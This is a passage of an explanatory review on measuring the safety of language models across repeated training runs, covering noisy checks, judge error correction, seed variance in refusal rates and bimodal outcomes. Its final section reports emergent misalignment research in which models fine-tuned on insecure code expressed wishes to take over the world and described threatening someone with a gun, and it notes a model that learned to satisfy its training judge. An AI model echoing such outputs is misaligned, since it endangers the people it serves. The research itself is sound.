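Training benchmarks have used joint conditions too. MLCommons required models in its Stable Diffusion benchmark to reach an FID of at most 90 and a CLIP score of at least 0.15. FID measures how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones, and CLIP measures how well each image fits its caption. A model could score well on FID by generating realistic images that don't match their captions.

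MLPerf later dropped this pair of scores. According to MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training* (2025), the replacement benchmark uses an image model called Flux.1 and has a single target, a validation loss of 0.586. The task force found that this loss correlates highly with both older scores and takes much less computation. A safety team probably can't simplify its target in the same way. One number can replace two if they improve together, but training a model to refuse more often tends to reduce harmful compliance while increasing refusals of harmless requests.

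The developer has to count joint successes directly, because she can't work them out from the separate pass rates. If nine of ten runs meet the harm limit, eight meet the limit on harmless refusals and nine meet the capability floor, then anywhere from six to eight runs meet all three. A run must also meet all three at the same checkpoint, so it misses the target if it is safe enough only after one epoch and capable enough only after three.

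### Why the first crossing is a poor criterion

Stopping a run when it first reaches the target, as MLPerf does, works reasonably well for a validation loss, which falls fairly steadily. But a safety score can pass and then fail again. Fraser and colleagues found that every model they fine-tuned was more harmful than the one it started from, so some fine-tuning runs would meet a safety limit before the first training step and then fail it.

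Whether safety improves or worsens can also change during a run. In most of the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, safety got worse in the first one or two epochs and then improved. Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery over five epochs, and it isn't clear why the results differ. In either case, reaching the target early in a run is little evidence that the model the developer will use meets it.

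Measurement noise makes the problem worse. Suppose that a run's true violation rate, the share of harmful prompts on which the model complies, is 3% throughout training. It should fail a limit of 2%. Each check uses 200 fresh prompts, so the model passes a check if it complies with four or fewer. The chance of that is

Σ (from *k* = 0 to 4) C(200, *k*) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.28,

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of 200. The developer checks every 30 steps, which makes 20 checks in a run. If they are independent, the chance that the model passes at least one is

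1 − (1 − 0.28)²⁰ ≈ 0.999.

So a run whose true rate never gets below 3% will almost certainly appear to reach 2% at some point, and checking more often makes this more likely. Reusing the same 200 prompts would reduce the number of lucky passes by making the checks more alike, but if those prompts happened to be easy, every run would look safer than it is at every check.

One remedy is a *hold period*, which requires the model to pass a set number of checks in a row. If the developer asks for three, the chance of passing any particular three checks drops to 0.28³, or about 2%. But a streak can begin at any of 18 points in the run, so the chance of getting one somewhere is still about 27%. A hold period also makes the target slightly harder for good runs to reach. A model with a true rate of 1% passes a single check about 95% of the time, and three in a row about 85% of the time.

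A *fresh confirmation set* works better. After a model passes its checks, the developer tests that checkpoint on prompts that played no part in choosing it. With 1,000 new prompts and the same 2% limit, a model whose true failure rate is 3% passes only about 3% of the time, while one at 1% passes more than 99% of the time. A model exactly at the limit still passes a little over half the time. Chang and colleagues used the same idea when they looked for the prompts that broke a model most often. They picked the prompts using half of the model's responses and measured its failure rate on the other half, so the chance failures that helped a prompt get picked didn't count toward the measured rate. The confirmation test has to be a single attempt, because a developer who returns to training after a failure and then tries another set is repeating noisy checks again.

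The developer can also fix the stopping point in advance, as her definition does. She tests the checkpoint at step 600 once on the 1,000 confirmation prompts, whatever happened earlier. This may discard a better checkpoint from step 450. To avoid that, she can make checkpoint selection part of the recipe, for example by running the confirmation test on the checkpoint with the best monitoring score. To report how long the property took to appear, she can record the first of three consecutive passes in runs whose final checkpoint succeeds.

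### When the judge is wrong

So far the calculations have assumed that the judge is always right. A real judge misses some harmful responses and flags some harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it leaves alone. The rate that the developer measures is then, on average,

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

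If a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and every run of the recipe has a true violation rate of 1%, the measured rate is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.93%. Given enough test prompts, every run would fail the 2% limit, although all of them should pass. Even a model with no violations would have a measured rate of 2%. A judge that catches only 60% of harmful responses and flags 0.1% of harmless ones would cause the opposite error. Runs with a true rate of 3% would have a measured rate of about 1.9%, and they would all pass. Training 50 more runs would not fix either mistake, because the same judge would shift all of their scores in the same direction.

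If she knows the judge's error rates, she can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first judge, (0.0293 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01, which recovers the 1%. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and shows where the bias changes direction. This judge overstates the rate of harm when the true rate is below about 29% and understates it above that. When violations are rare, there are far more harmless responses to flag by mistake than violations to miss, so specificity matters most.

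The developer has to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty of its own. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the part of the standard error that comes from specificity is

(1 − true rate) × √(specificity × (1 − specificity) / *m*) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where *m* is the number of harmless responses with human labels. With *m* = 500, the 95% margin from this part alone is about ±1.3 percentage points, which is very wide for a limit of 2%. She would need more than 9,000 labels to bring it down to ±0.3. All her runs share this error too, so averaging over them doesn't reduce it.

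Having people reread only the responses that the judge flags takes much less work. If the true rate is 2%, the judge flags about 39 of the 1,000 responses, and about 19 of those are harmful. The corrected rate is 1.9%, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the harmful responses that the judge missed. For larger studies, people can reread a sample of the flagged responses and multiply the measured rate by the share that they confirm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects its rates this way, as do Chang and colleagues, whose judge counted almost twice as many failures as human annotators did.

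A judge's error rates have to be measured on responses like the ones in the test. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tried four safety judges on 100 responses with human labels, half of them harmful. One, Llama Guard 3, flagged 12% of the safe responses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the same judge and measured rates as low as 1.75%, which would be impossible if it flagged 12% of safe responses everywhere. Its false-alarm rate must therefore depend on the responses, and plain refusals are probably easy to judge. Writing style also affects error rates. When Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the responses as stories, the share of harmful responses that another judge missed rose from 12% to 36%, although the human labels stayed the same.

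The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a number near zero magnifies every error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial tests and found that the judges did only slightly better than guessing on average.

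When comparing two models, applying one set of judge error rates to both can make the better one look worse, with a seemingly conclusive confidence interval, if the judge's error rates differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the denominator for one judge deciding whether answers to biology questions were correct, and found 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. The developer can probably pool labels from several runs of one recipe, since their responses should be similar in style, though she ought to check this on a few runs. She should not reuse error rates from a different recipe or a much earlier checkpoint.

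### Reporting the score beside the verdict

A pass-or-fail result discards information. Under a 2% limit, runs at 1.9% and 2.1% get opposite verdicts although they are practically the same, and runs at 2.1% and 40% get the same one. Consider the violation rates of two invented recipes:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
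| Recipe B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 14% |

A and B both succeed in four runs out of five, but most developers would treat them very differently. The averages, 1.9% for A and about 3% for B, are also misleading, because B usually gives a much safer model.

Some of the loss happens earlier, when the judge gives each response a single label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) points out that such a label ignores whether a response was helpful or carried enough warnings. Fraser and colleagues rated the toxicity of hate speech that their models had agreed to write, on a scale from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning, the average for their Mistral model was only around 0.3, but some outputs were highly toxic. A compliance rate would have counted mild and severe outputs equally.

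The developer still needs a pass or fail verdict for each run, because she either releases a model or doesn't, and because an average can't show whether each run met all its limits at once. She should publish each run's score on every condition next to its verdict. She must keep the limit she set before training, since moving it to 2.3% afterwards would make all of recipe A's runs pass. But other people can apply their own limits to the published scores. If a hospital tolerates only 1%, for example, none of A's runs pass, but four of B's still do.

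## How much safety behaviour differs between runs of one recipe

Recipes A and B are made up. Measuring a real spread requires running the same training several times, and most safety researchers train each model only once. A few have repeated the training, and the spread they found depends on how much of it they repeated. Repeating only the safety training on the same base model typically changes the failure rate by one or two percentage points. In the one large study that also repeated the pretraining, the rate changed by about three and a half percentage points, and the new models failed on noticeably different prompts.

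### The 150-model study

Chat models are trained in two main stages. *Pretraining* teaches a network to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. *Post-training* turns that base model into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Chang and colleagues asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model that fails on the same prompts.

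They began with DataDecide, a public collection of base models in several sizes, and mainly used the one-billion-parameter models. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, the collection has three models of this size that differ only in the seed for their initial weights and data order. The study therefore has 25 recipes that differ only in their pretraining data.

The team then post-trained each of the 75 base models twice, using the same examples in two different orders. They first fine-tuned each model on sample answers, some of them refusals, and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. The 25 datasets, three pretraining seeds and two post-training seeds gave 150 models.

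Each model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. A judge model called WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not, for nearly ten million responses across all models. A model's *profile* is the set of its non-refusal rates on all the prompts.

### Which prompts a model fails on

Chang and colleagues compared two models by correlating the models' profiles. A correlation of 1 means the two models' scores rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, and 0 means one model's scores don't help predict the other's. Because 20 responses give only a rough estimate of a model's true rate on a prompt, even two identical models would correlate below 1. The team corrected for this noise in two steps.

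The first step measures how noisy each profile is. They calculated a model's profile once from its odd-numbered responses and once from its even-numbered ones, then correlated the two halves. Suppose this correlation, *h*, is 0.90. Each half contains only ten responses per prompt, so the full profile is more reliable than either half. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much:

reliability = 2*h* / (1 + *h*) = 1.80 / 1.90 ≈ 0.947.

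The second step divides the correlation between two models, *r*, by the reliability of their profiles:

corrected correlation = *r* / √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2).

If both models have a reliability of 0.947 and their profiles correlate at 0.76, the corrected correlation is 0.76 / 0.947, or about 0.80. The study's averages were:

| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation | 95% interval |
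|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 0.982–0.985 |
| Pretraining run, on the same data | 0.811 | 0.804–0.817 |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | 0.766–0.788 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one profile that the other can predict. That share is about 97% for two models built on the same base model, 66% for two pretraining runs on the same data, and 61% for two runs on different data. A new pretraining run therefore changes the profile a lot, and changing the data as well adds little. The three kinds of pair ranked in this order for all 25 recipes.

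The effect looks smaller on the prompts that matter most. On the tenth of prompts where one model failed most often, a model from another pretraining run on the same data failed 93% as often, and a model with the same base failed 99% as often. So a model from a new run still fails on most of the worst prompts, although its behaviour on any single one is less predictable. Of the prompts that one model failed on at least nine times in ten, 75% also reached that failure rate with a model that had the same base, and 61% did with a model from another run.

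Part of any two models' agreement comes from the prompts themselves, because nearly every model refuses the plainest requests and fails on the hardest wordings. One set of 1,212 prompts combined 300 requests with 91 reusable wordings, so Chang and colleagues could estimate the average difficulty of each request and wording and subtract it. Sharing a base model raised the correlation between two models by 0.210 before the subtraction and by 0.525 after it. Using only the remaining profiles, the team matched all 75 pairs of models with a common base. With just 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still found the right match 98% of the time.

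This affects a developer who keeps a list of prompts that made her last model behave unsafely and tests each new model on it. The list should work well if she only repeats the safety training. If she moves to a newly pretrained base model, even one trained on the same data, the list will miss some of its weaknesses, and she needs to search for failures again.

### How often a model fails

A correlation is unaffected by the overall level of the scores. If one model's failure rate is ten percentage points higher than another's on every prompt, their profiles correlate perfectly, even though the first model is less safe. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed each model's average failure rate separately, and split its variance across the 150 models into three parts.

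| Source of variance | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe (pretraining data) | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The data helps determine how often a model fails, but has little effect on which prompts it fails on. The post-training seed also affects the failure rate more than the correlation of 0.984 would suggest. A new seed probably raises or lowers a model's scores on most prompts together, which changes the average but barely changes the profile's shape.

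The intervals are too wide to rank the three sources with confidence. The recipe could account for as little as 12% of the differences between models, in which case chance would account for most of them. Even at the lower ends of their intervals, the two sources of chance are too large to ignore.

Runs of one recipe differ enough to mislead anyone who trains only one model per recipe. A single model's average failure rate has a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of its recipe's long-run average. The averages of the 25 recipes have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the error is about as large as the differences between recipes. Across all pairs of recipes, comparing one model from each put the two recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages 23.4% of the time. This is close to the 25% expected if the errors and the real differences are normally distributed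 and equally large.

With three base models per recipe, each post-trained once, the standard error falls to 1.99 points, which is 3.44 / √3. Post-training one base model three times is far cheaper, since it took about a twenty-fifth of the computing time of pretraining, but it helps much less. According to the variance shares, pretraining accounts for 32 / (32 + 19), or about 63%, of the variance within a recipe. Repeating only the post-training leaves that part untouched, so the standard error would be roughly

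3.44 × √(0.63 + 0.37/3) ≈ 3.0 points.

Even with hundreds of post-training seeds, it would stay above 2.7 points. Both figures are rough because the shares behind them are so uncertain. A developer who will always build on the same base model doesn't need to worry about this, since only the post-training part of the variance affects her.

### Pretraining again from the same seed

Each new pretraining run in these comparisons also had a new seed. To test whether the seed explained the differences, Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed. The reruns started from the same weights and read the data in the same order. They differed from each other only in the order in which the graphics processors finished their additions. Both used different hardware and software from the original run.

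In a short test, the weights of runs like these differed by a few millionths of their overall size after the first training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. The first full rerun's final weights were 94% as far from the original model's as those of a run with a different seed.

The models' behaviour diverged almost as much as it did between runs with different seeds. The team post-trained the original and both reruns with four seeds each and compared the resulting models' profiles. Models from different runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs of this recipe with different seeds and 0.985 for models sharing a base model. Reusing the original run's seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap. The two reruns were hardly closer to each other (0.851) than to the original (0.839 and 0.842), so the change of hardware and software seems to have mattered little.

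The team also trained runs that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with the original. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, against 0.823 for runs that shared neither. A model's particular weaknesses therefore appear to develop during the run rather than being fixed by its starting point or data order. All these reruns use one recipe, and the intervals account for variation in the prompts but not in the base model. Still, a developer who wants to keep a base model's behaviour should save its weights, because rerunning with the same seed won't reproduce that behaviour unless she has also made the arithmetic exactly repeatable, as the OPEN-1B team did.

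### Fine-tuning seeds and the last stretch of pretraining

Fraser and colleagues held the base model fixed and changed only the fine-tuning seed, which is the situation most developers are in. The widest gap between seeds came from a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for four epochs on Dolly, a general instruction dataset. It fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. This gap is much larger than the post-training effect in the 150-model study would suggest, but there are two reasons to expect a large gap here.

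One is that this is the most extreme result of many. With two models, two datasets and five epochs, there were 20 places to look for a wide gap at this sampling temperature, and the other 19 were narrower. The other reason is the size of the test, which had 440 requests. If all five models had the same true rate of 77%, random sampling of their responses could still give scores with a standard deviation of up to

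√(0.77 × 0.23 / 440) ≈ 2.0 points.

The highest and lowest of five such scores would be almost five points apart on average. Measurement noise could therefore explain up to about half of the nine-point gap.

Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the models more harmful with every seed, so one run would have been enough to show this. But they point out that the gap between Llama models sampled at temperature zero and at 0.7 was so small that a researcher with a single fine-tuned model might have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature, depending on the seed.

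Altering only the end of pretraining is a bigger change than using a new fine-tuning seed, but a smaller one than repeating the whole pretraining run. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from a partly trained one-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, using a different source for each. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety text, which contained descriptions of harmful situations, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. They then applied the same fine-tuning and DPO to every branch, with three seeds.

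After fine-tuning, the web and safety branches were within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one. But DPO, which used general preference data and wasn't meant to affect safety, reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.8 and 0.1 points.

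The two branches also differed after reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both learned the task equally well, but the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1. The standard deviations were larger here, at about three points each. The difference between the branches varied much less, averaging 10.8 points with a standard deviation of 1.0, because seeds with large losses in one branch usually had large losses in the other. When two recipes can share seeds, comparing them seed by seed can remove much of the noise.

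The six branches differ in their data on purpose, so they are different recipes, and the differences between them aren't run-to-run variance. They still show how a difference between base models can stay hidden until later training reveals it. Two pretraining runs of one recipe could differ in the same way, and a developer who tests their models only after fine-tuning might wrongly treat them as interchangeable.

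The benefit of the safety text has limits. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by looking for set phrases near the start of a response. A separate classifier agreed with 97–99% of these labels, but it found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' responses were. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests. The effect shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of the total, from 9.1 points at the original branching point to 3.0 points when branching after 504 billion tokens and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point effect had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it could easily be zero.

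### Why new safety methods report a small spread

Results in some recent papers on safety training suggest that seeds matter little. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning against a second model that learns to write adversarial prompts. The method was run with three seeds on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and each trained model was tested on 2,000 adversarial prompts. The rates of unsafe responses were 6.8%, 6.2% and 7.6%. An earlier method, MAGIC, averaged 19.7% over three seeds.

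In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to refuse partly by recognising the usual chat formatting, and so become less safe without it. On Qwen3-1.7B, with three seeds, removing the formatting lowered the safety score by an average of 23.8 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 11.9 points after their method. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 34.1% to 27.9%.

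The table compares these results with the earlier ones. The last column gives the difference each study was meant to detect. For the 150-model study, this is the standard deviation between recipes.

| Study and condition | Average result | Spread between runs | Difference of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, new pretraining and post-training | 52.8% not refused | 3.4 points | 3.5 points |
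| Lu and colleagues, web branch | 32.2 points of refusal lost | 0.8 points | 8.2 points |
| Yu and colleagues, MAGIC | 19.7% unsafe | 1.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Yu and colleagues, DACE | 6.9% unsafe | 0.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning | 23.8 points of safety lost | 2.4 points | 11.9 points |
| Liu and colleagues, new method | 11.9 points of safety lost | 1.0 points | 11.9 points |

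The effects in the two methods papers are five to eight times the larger of the two spreads, so three seeds are enough to show that the new method scored better on the chosen measure. The spreads are 8–10% of the average result, which is higher than the figure of about 6.5% in the 150-model study. DACE's spread of 0.7 points looks small mainly because its failure rate is low.

Smaller effects in the same papers are less certain. Yu and colleagues credit one component of DACE with lowering the unsafe rate from 19.8% to 17.8%, based on one run of each version. MAGIC's rate varied more than that across three seeds of the same method, from 18.1% to 21.2%, so the improvement may be mostly luck. Yu and colleagues are more careful about willingness to answer harmless questions, where they attribute the difference between the methods' scores, 94.2% and 94.1%, to seed noise.

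A small spread also doesn't guarantee that every run meets a safety target. If a developer required an unsafe rate of at most 7%, one of the three DACE runs would fail.

The starting model is another part of the explanation. All three DACE runs began from the same released version of Qwen2.5-7B, so they contain no variation from pretraining, which was the larger source of chance in the 150-model study. That is fair when comparing two ways of training one model, but Yu and colleagues didn't repeat the runs on the other two models they tested, where the spread could differ. Liu and colleagues likewise repeated runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while their main results come from single runs of models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

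Three runs are too few to measure a spread well. If results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. For DACE, that interval is 0.4 to 4.4 points. Three runs are also likely to miss rare failures. If one run in ten produced an unsafe model, all three runs would produce safe models 73% of the time.

### Small models and imperfect judges

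The choice of judge can change these results more than the seed does. The judge that scored DACE had also supplied the reward during training, so the model had learned to satisfy that judge. Yu and colleagues rescored the run with 6.8% unsafe responses using WildGuard and GPT-4o, and the rate rose to 25.7% with both. That is a difference of about 19 percentage points, whereas changing the seed had moved the rate by less than one.

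DACE's lead over MAGIC also depended on the judge. On the same prompts, MAGIC scored 46.7% under WildGuard, giving DACE a lead of 21 points, but 26.2% under GPT-4o, giving DACE a lead of half a point. DACE still did better than MAGIC in most of the other tests under both judges, so its advantage is probably real, though its size is unclear. The new judges scored only one DACE run per model, so the spread between DACE runs under those judges is unknown.

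In the 150-model study, the average failure rate was 52.8% based on WildGuard's labels, but after checking those labels by hand, Chang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 27.8%, with an interval of 23.0–32.4%. If the labels overstate every model's rate by the same factor, the true standard error is about 1.8 points, not 3.44. The true differences between recipes would also be smaller by the same factor, so just as many comparisons would rank the recipes in the wrong order. If the labels overstate some models' rates more than others, part of the apparent spread comes from labelling errors.

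The finding about which prompts models fail on has better support. Two team members labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. Sharing a base model raised the correlation by 0.156 using their labels, compared with 0.203 using the judge's. The interval around the human figure is wide (0.036–0.294) but excludes zero.

The evidence on pretraining comes from a narrow range of models. The 25 datasets are varied, but all the base models have the same basic architecture and went through nearly the same post-training. When the team replaced the safety examples for one dataset, the benefit of sharing a base model hardly changed, at 0.178 instead of 0.175. With smaller models on that dataset, the benefit was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The effect is not limited to one size, but even the largest of these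 models is small and saw only 100 billion tokens in pretraining. The finished version of the model that Lu and colleagues branched also has one billion parameters, but it saw 4 trillion tokens. Longer training might make separate runs more alike or let them drift further apart, and these experiments can't show which.

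## Outcomes that appear in some runs and not in others

A standard deviation summarises runs well when they differ by degree, as the refusal rates in most of the seed studies above seem to. But with some recipes, most runs learn the intended behaviour, a few do not, and hardly any end up in between. Statisticians call such results *bimodal* because a plot of them has two peaks. Experiments with up to 250 seeds per setting provide good evidence of this for several capabilities. The evidence for safety properties is weaker, partly because safety researchers often train only two or three models per recipe.

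### A mean that describes no run

Suppose the developer trains her refusal model ten times. Eight runs have a violation rate of 1%, and two have a rate of 40%. The mean is

(8 × 1% + 2 × 40%) / 10 = 8.8%,

and no run is anywhere near it. The standard deviation is 16.4 points, so "8.8% ± 16.4" includes impossible negative rates and still leaves out both bad runs. A reader who assumed a bell curve with these values would expect about a third of runs to meet the 2% limit and about 3% of runs to reach 40% or more. In fact 80% meet the limit and 20% reach 40%. The median, 1%, hides the bad runs completely.

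The mean can also hide why a recipe improved. Suppose she changes the training data and the mean falls to 4.9%. That could be because only one run in ten now fails, still at 40%, or because two still fail, but at 20.5%. Only the first change would make her next run more likely to succeed, because a model at 20.5% still misses the limit.

### One hundred models with the same test score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early demonstration in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93% of the examples on average.

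McCoy and colleagues then used a diagnostic test called HANS, in which matching words between the sentences often gives the wrong answer. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on examples of this type ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%.

A model can do well on the training data by checking whether the words of one sentence all appear in the other, or by learning how word order affects meaning. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the data equally well, so small random differences decide which one a training run reaches. The models' scores covered a wide range and did not form two distinct groups. However, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the models that failed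 on these word-matching examples and the models that did better lie in separate *basins*, which are regions of low error in the space of possible weights, separated by higher error.

The developer could have the same problem. Her model might learn to recognise harm, or it might learn the phrasing typical of the harmful requests in her 10,000 examples. She can't tell which it has learned from test prompts in the same style, so she should also test the model on harmful requests that look quite different from the training data.

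### How the share of successful runs changes with scale

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on two arithmetic tasks. They used 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting, enough to see the whole distribution of outcomes. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

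The smallest models trained on addition all failed. A group of successful runs, defined as those with more than 20% accuracy, appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually see the most common outcome at each size. That outcome switches from failure to success at some larger size, and the switch looks like a sudden new ability.

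Larger models were not always more reliable. In the counting task, as width increased, the share of successful runs fell over a range of widths before rising again, although the successful runs themselves kept improving. A developer who moves a safety recipe to a bigger model therefore can't assume that it will succeed more often.

Zhao and colleagues ran two more experiments closer to ordinary language modelling, with 80 seeds per setting. In one, they gave pretrained Qwen2.5 models a random final attention layer and output layer, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. In the other, they trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. A model that uses the correct rule scores 100% on the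 test, and one that uses the wrong rule scores 0%.

| Task and model | Training data | Scores across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 0.5 billion parameters | 5% MMLU | Most near 0% |
| MMLU, 0.5 billion parameters | 10% MMLU | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| MMLU, 0.5 billion parameters | Over 20% MMLU | All around 25% or more |
| MMLU, 1.5 billion parameters | 10% MMLU | All around 25% or more |
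| Questions, 3 layers | 90% favouring the correct rule | One group around 70% |
| Questions, 6 layers | 90% favouring the correct rule | Most at 100%, some at 0% |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so many runs in the better group may have learned little more than the required answer format, which the runs near 0% had not learned. A larger model or more relevant data removed the split on MMLU, but in the grammar task a larger model created one, because the three-layer models could not apply either rule consistently. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all of the adjustable part of the training data favoured the correct one.

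### Telling a real split from an effect of the metric

Pass-or-fail verdicts always form two groups, however the underlying scores are distributed. Recipes A and B from the earlier example each failed once in five runs. A's failing run scored just above its other runs, while B's scored far above its other runs, so only B shows any sign of a separate group.

A strict scoring rule can have a similar effect that is harder to notice. An addition answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of 40 digits right with probability *p*, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁴⁰:

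- 1.5% when *p* is 0.90;
- 13% when *p* is 0.95;
- 67% when *p* is 0.99.

Two runs whose per-digit accuracy differs by only a few points could therefore look like a complete failure and a clear success. Other researchers have argued that many sudden jumps in ability are a "mirage" of this kind.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether the runs still split into groups when they replaced accuracy with a measure that has no threshold. For each addition answer, they took the loss on the model's worst token, which changes smoothly with the probabilities the model assigns. The addition runs still formed two groups. On MMLU they used the ordinary loss and applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results are from the closest distribution with a single peak. The test rejected a single peak for the 10% mixture (*p* < 0.001). The loss on general training text, by contrast, had one smooth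 peak across seeds. In some settings, groups appeared in the loss but not in accuracy, because many different failing models have accuracy close to zero.

The developer can do the same with a graded measure, such as the share of 20 responses per prompt that comply or a harm score from 0 to 10. If the runs still separate, the threshold did not cause the split. A dip test would probably miss a separate group of two runs among ten, so she has to compare the gap with the measurement noise. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points for a run at 1% and 1.5 for a run at 40%, so noise can't explain the 39-point gap between them.

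When the gap between runs is smaller, a researcher can retest every run on fresh prompts to see whether the same ones fail. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* shows why this helps. It reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the smaller model's error rate was 0.80 percentage points, but 0.21 after subtracting the noise due to the test set's limited size. The 15% of its runs that did best on one set of examples beat the average by only 0.09 points on another. The larger model's standard deviation fell only from 2.24 to 2.08 points after the same correction, so its runs really did differ.

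Reading the failing outputs can show what went wrong. The three seeds in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and the paper interprets the low score as an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter. The low-scoring model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so its low score was partly a failure to follow instructions. The paper's estimate that about one run in three fails this way is based on that single failing run.

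### Emergent misalignment across seeds

*Emergent misalignment* is a safety failure that seems likely to appear in some runs and not others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then produced harmful answers to unrelated questions, including some that expressed a wish to take over the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions the team picked for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

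Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They trained every model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code to measure how much of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and a judge model rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code and wrote about threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

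The table gives the difference in average rating between the secure and insecure versions of five models. A larger number means more misalignment from the insecure code. The other seven models had no significant difference with either seed.

| Model | Parameters | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
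| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that two models became misaligned consistently and three did so with only one of their two seeds. This classification depends on a significance threshold, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the three models flipped between two states. Llama's 0.99 is almost the same as Qwen3-235B's 1.02, which counts as misaligned. All ten differences point in the same direction, and two seeds per model are too few to reveal separate groups. The seed changed the severity of misalignment by up to 1.4 points out of 10, but this table does not show that it determined whether misalignment occurred.

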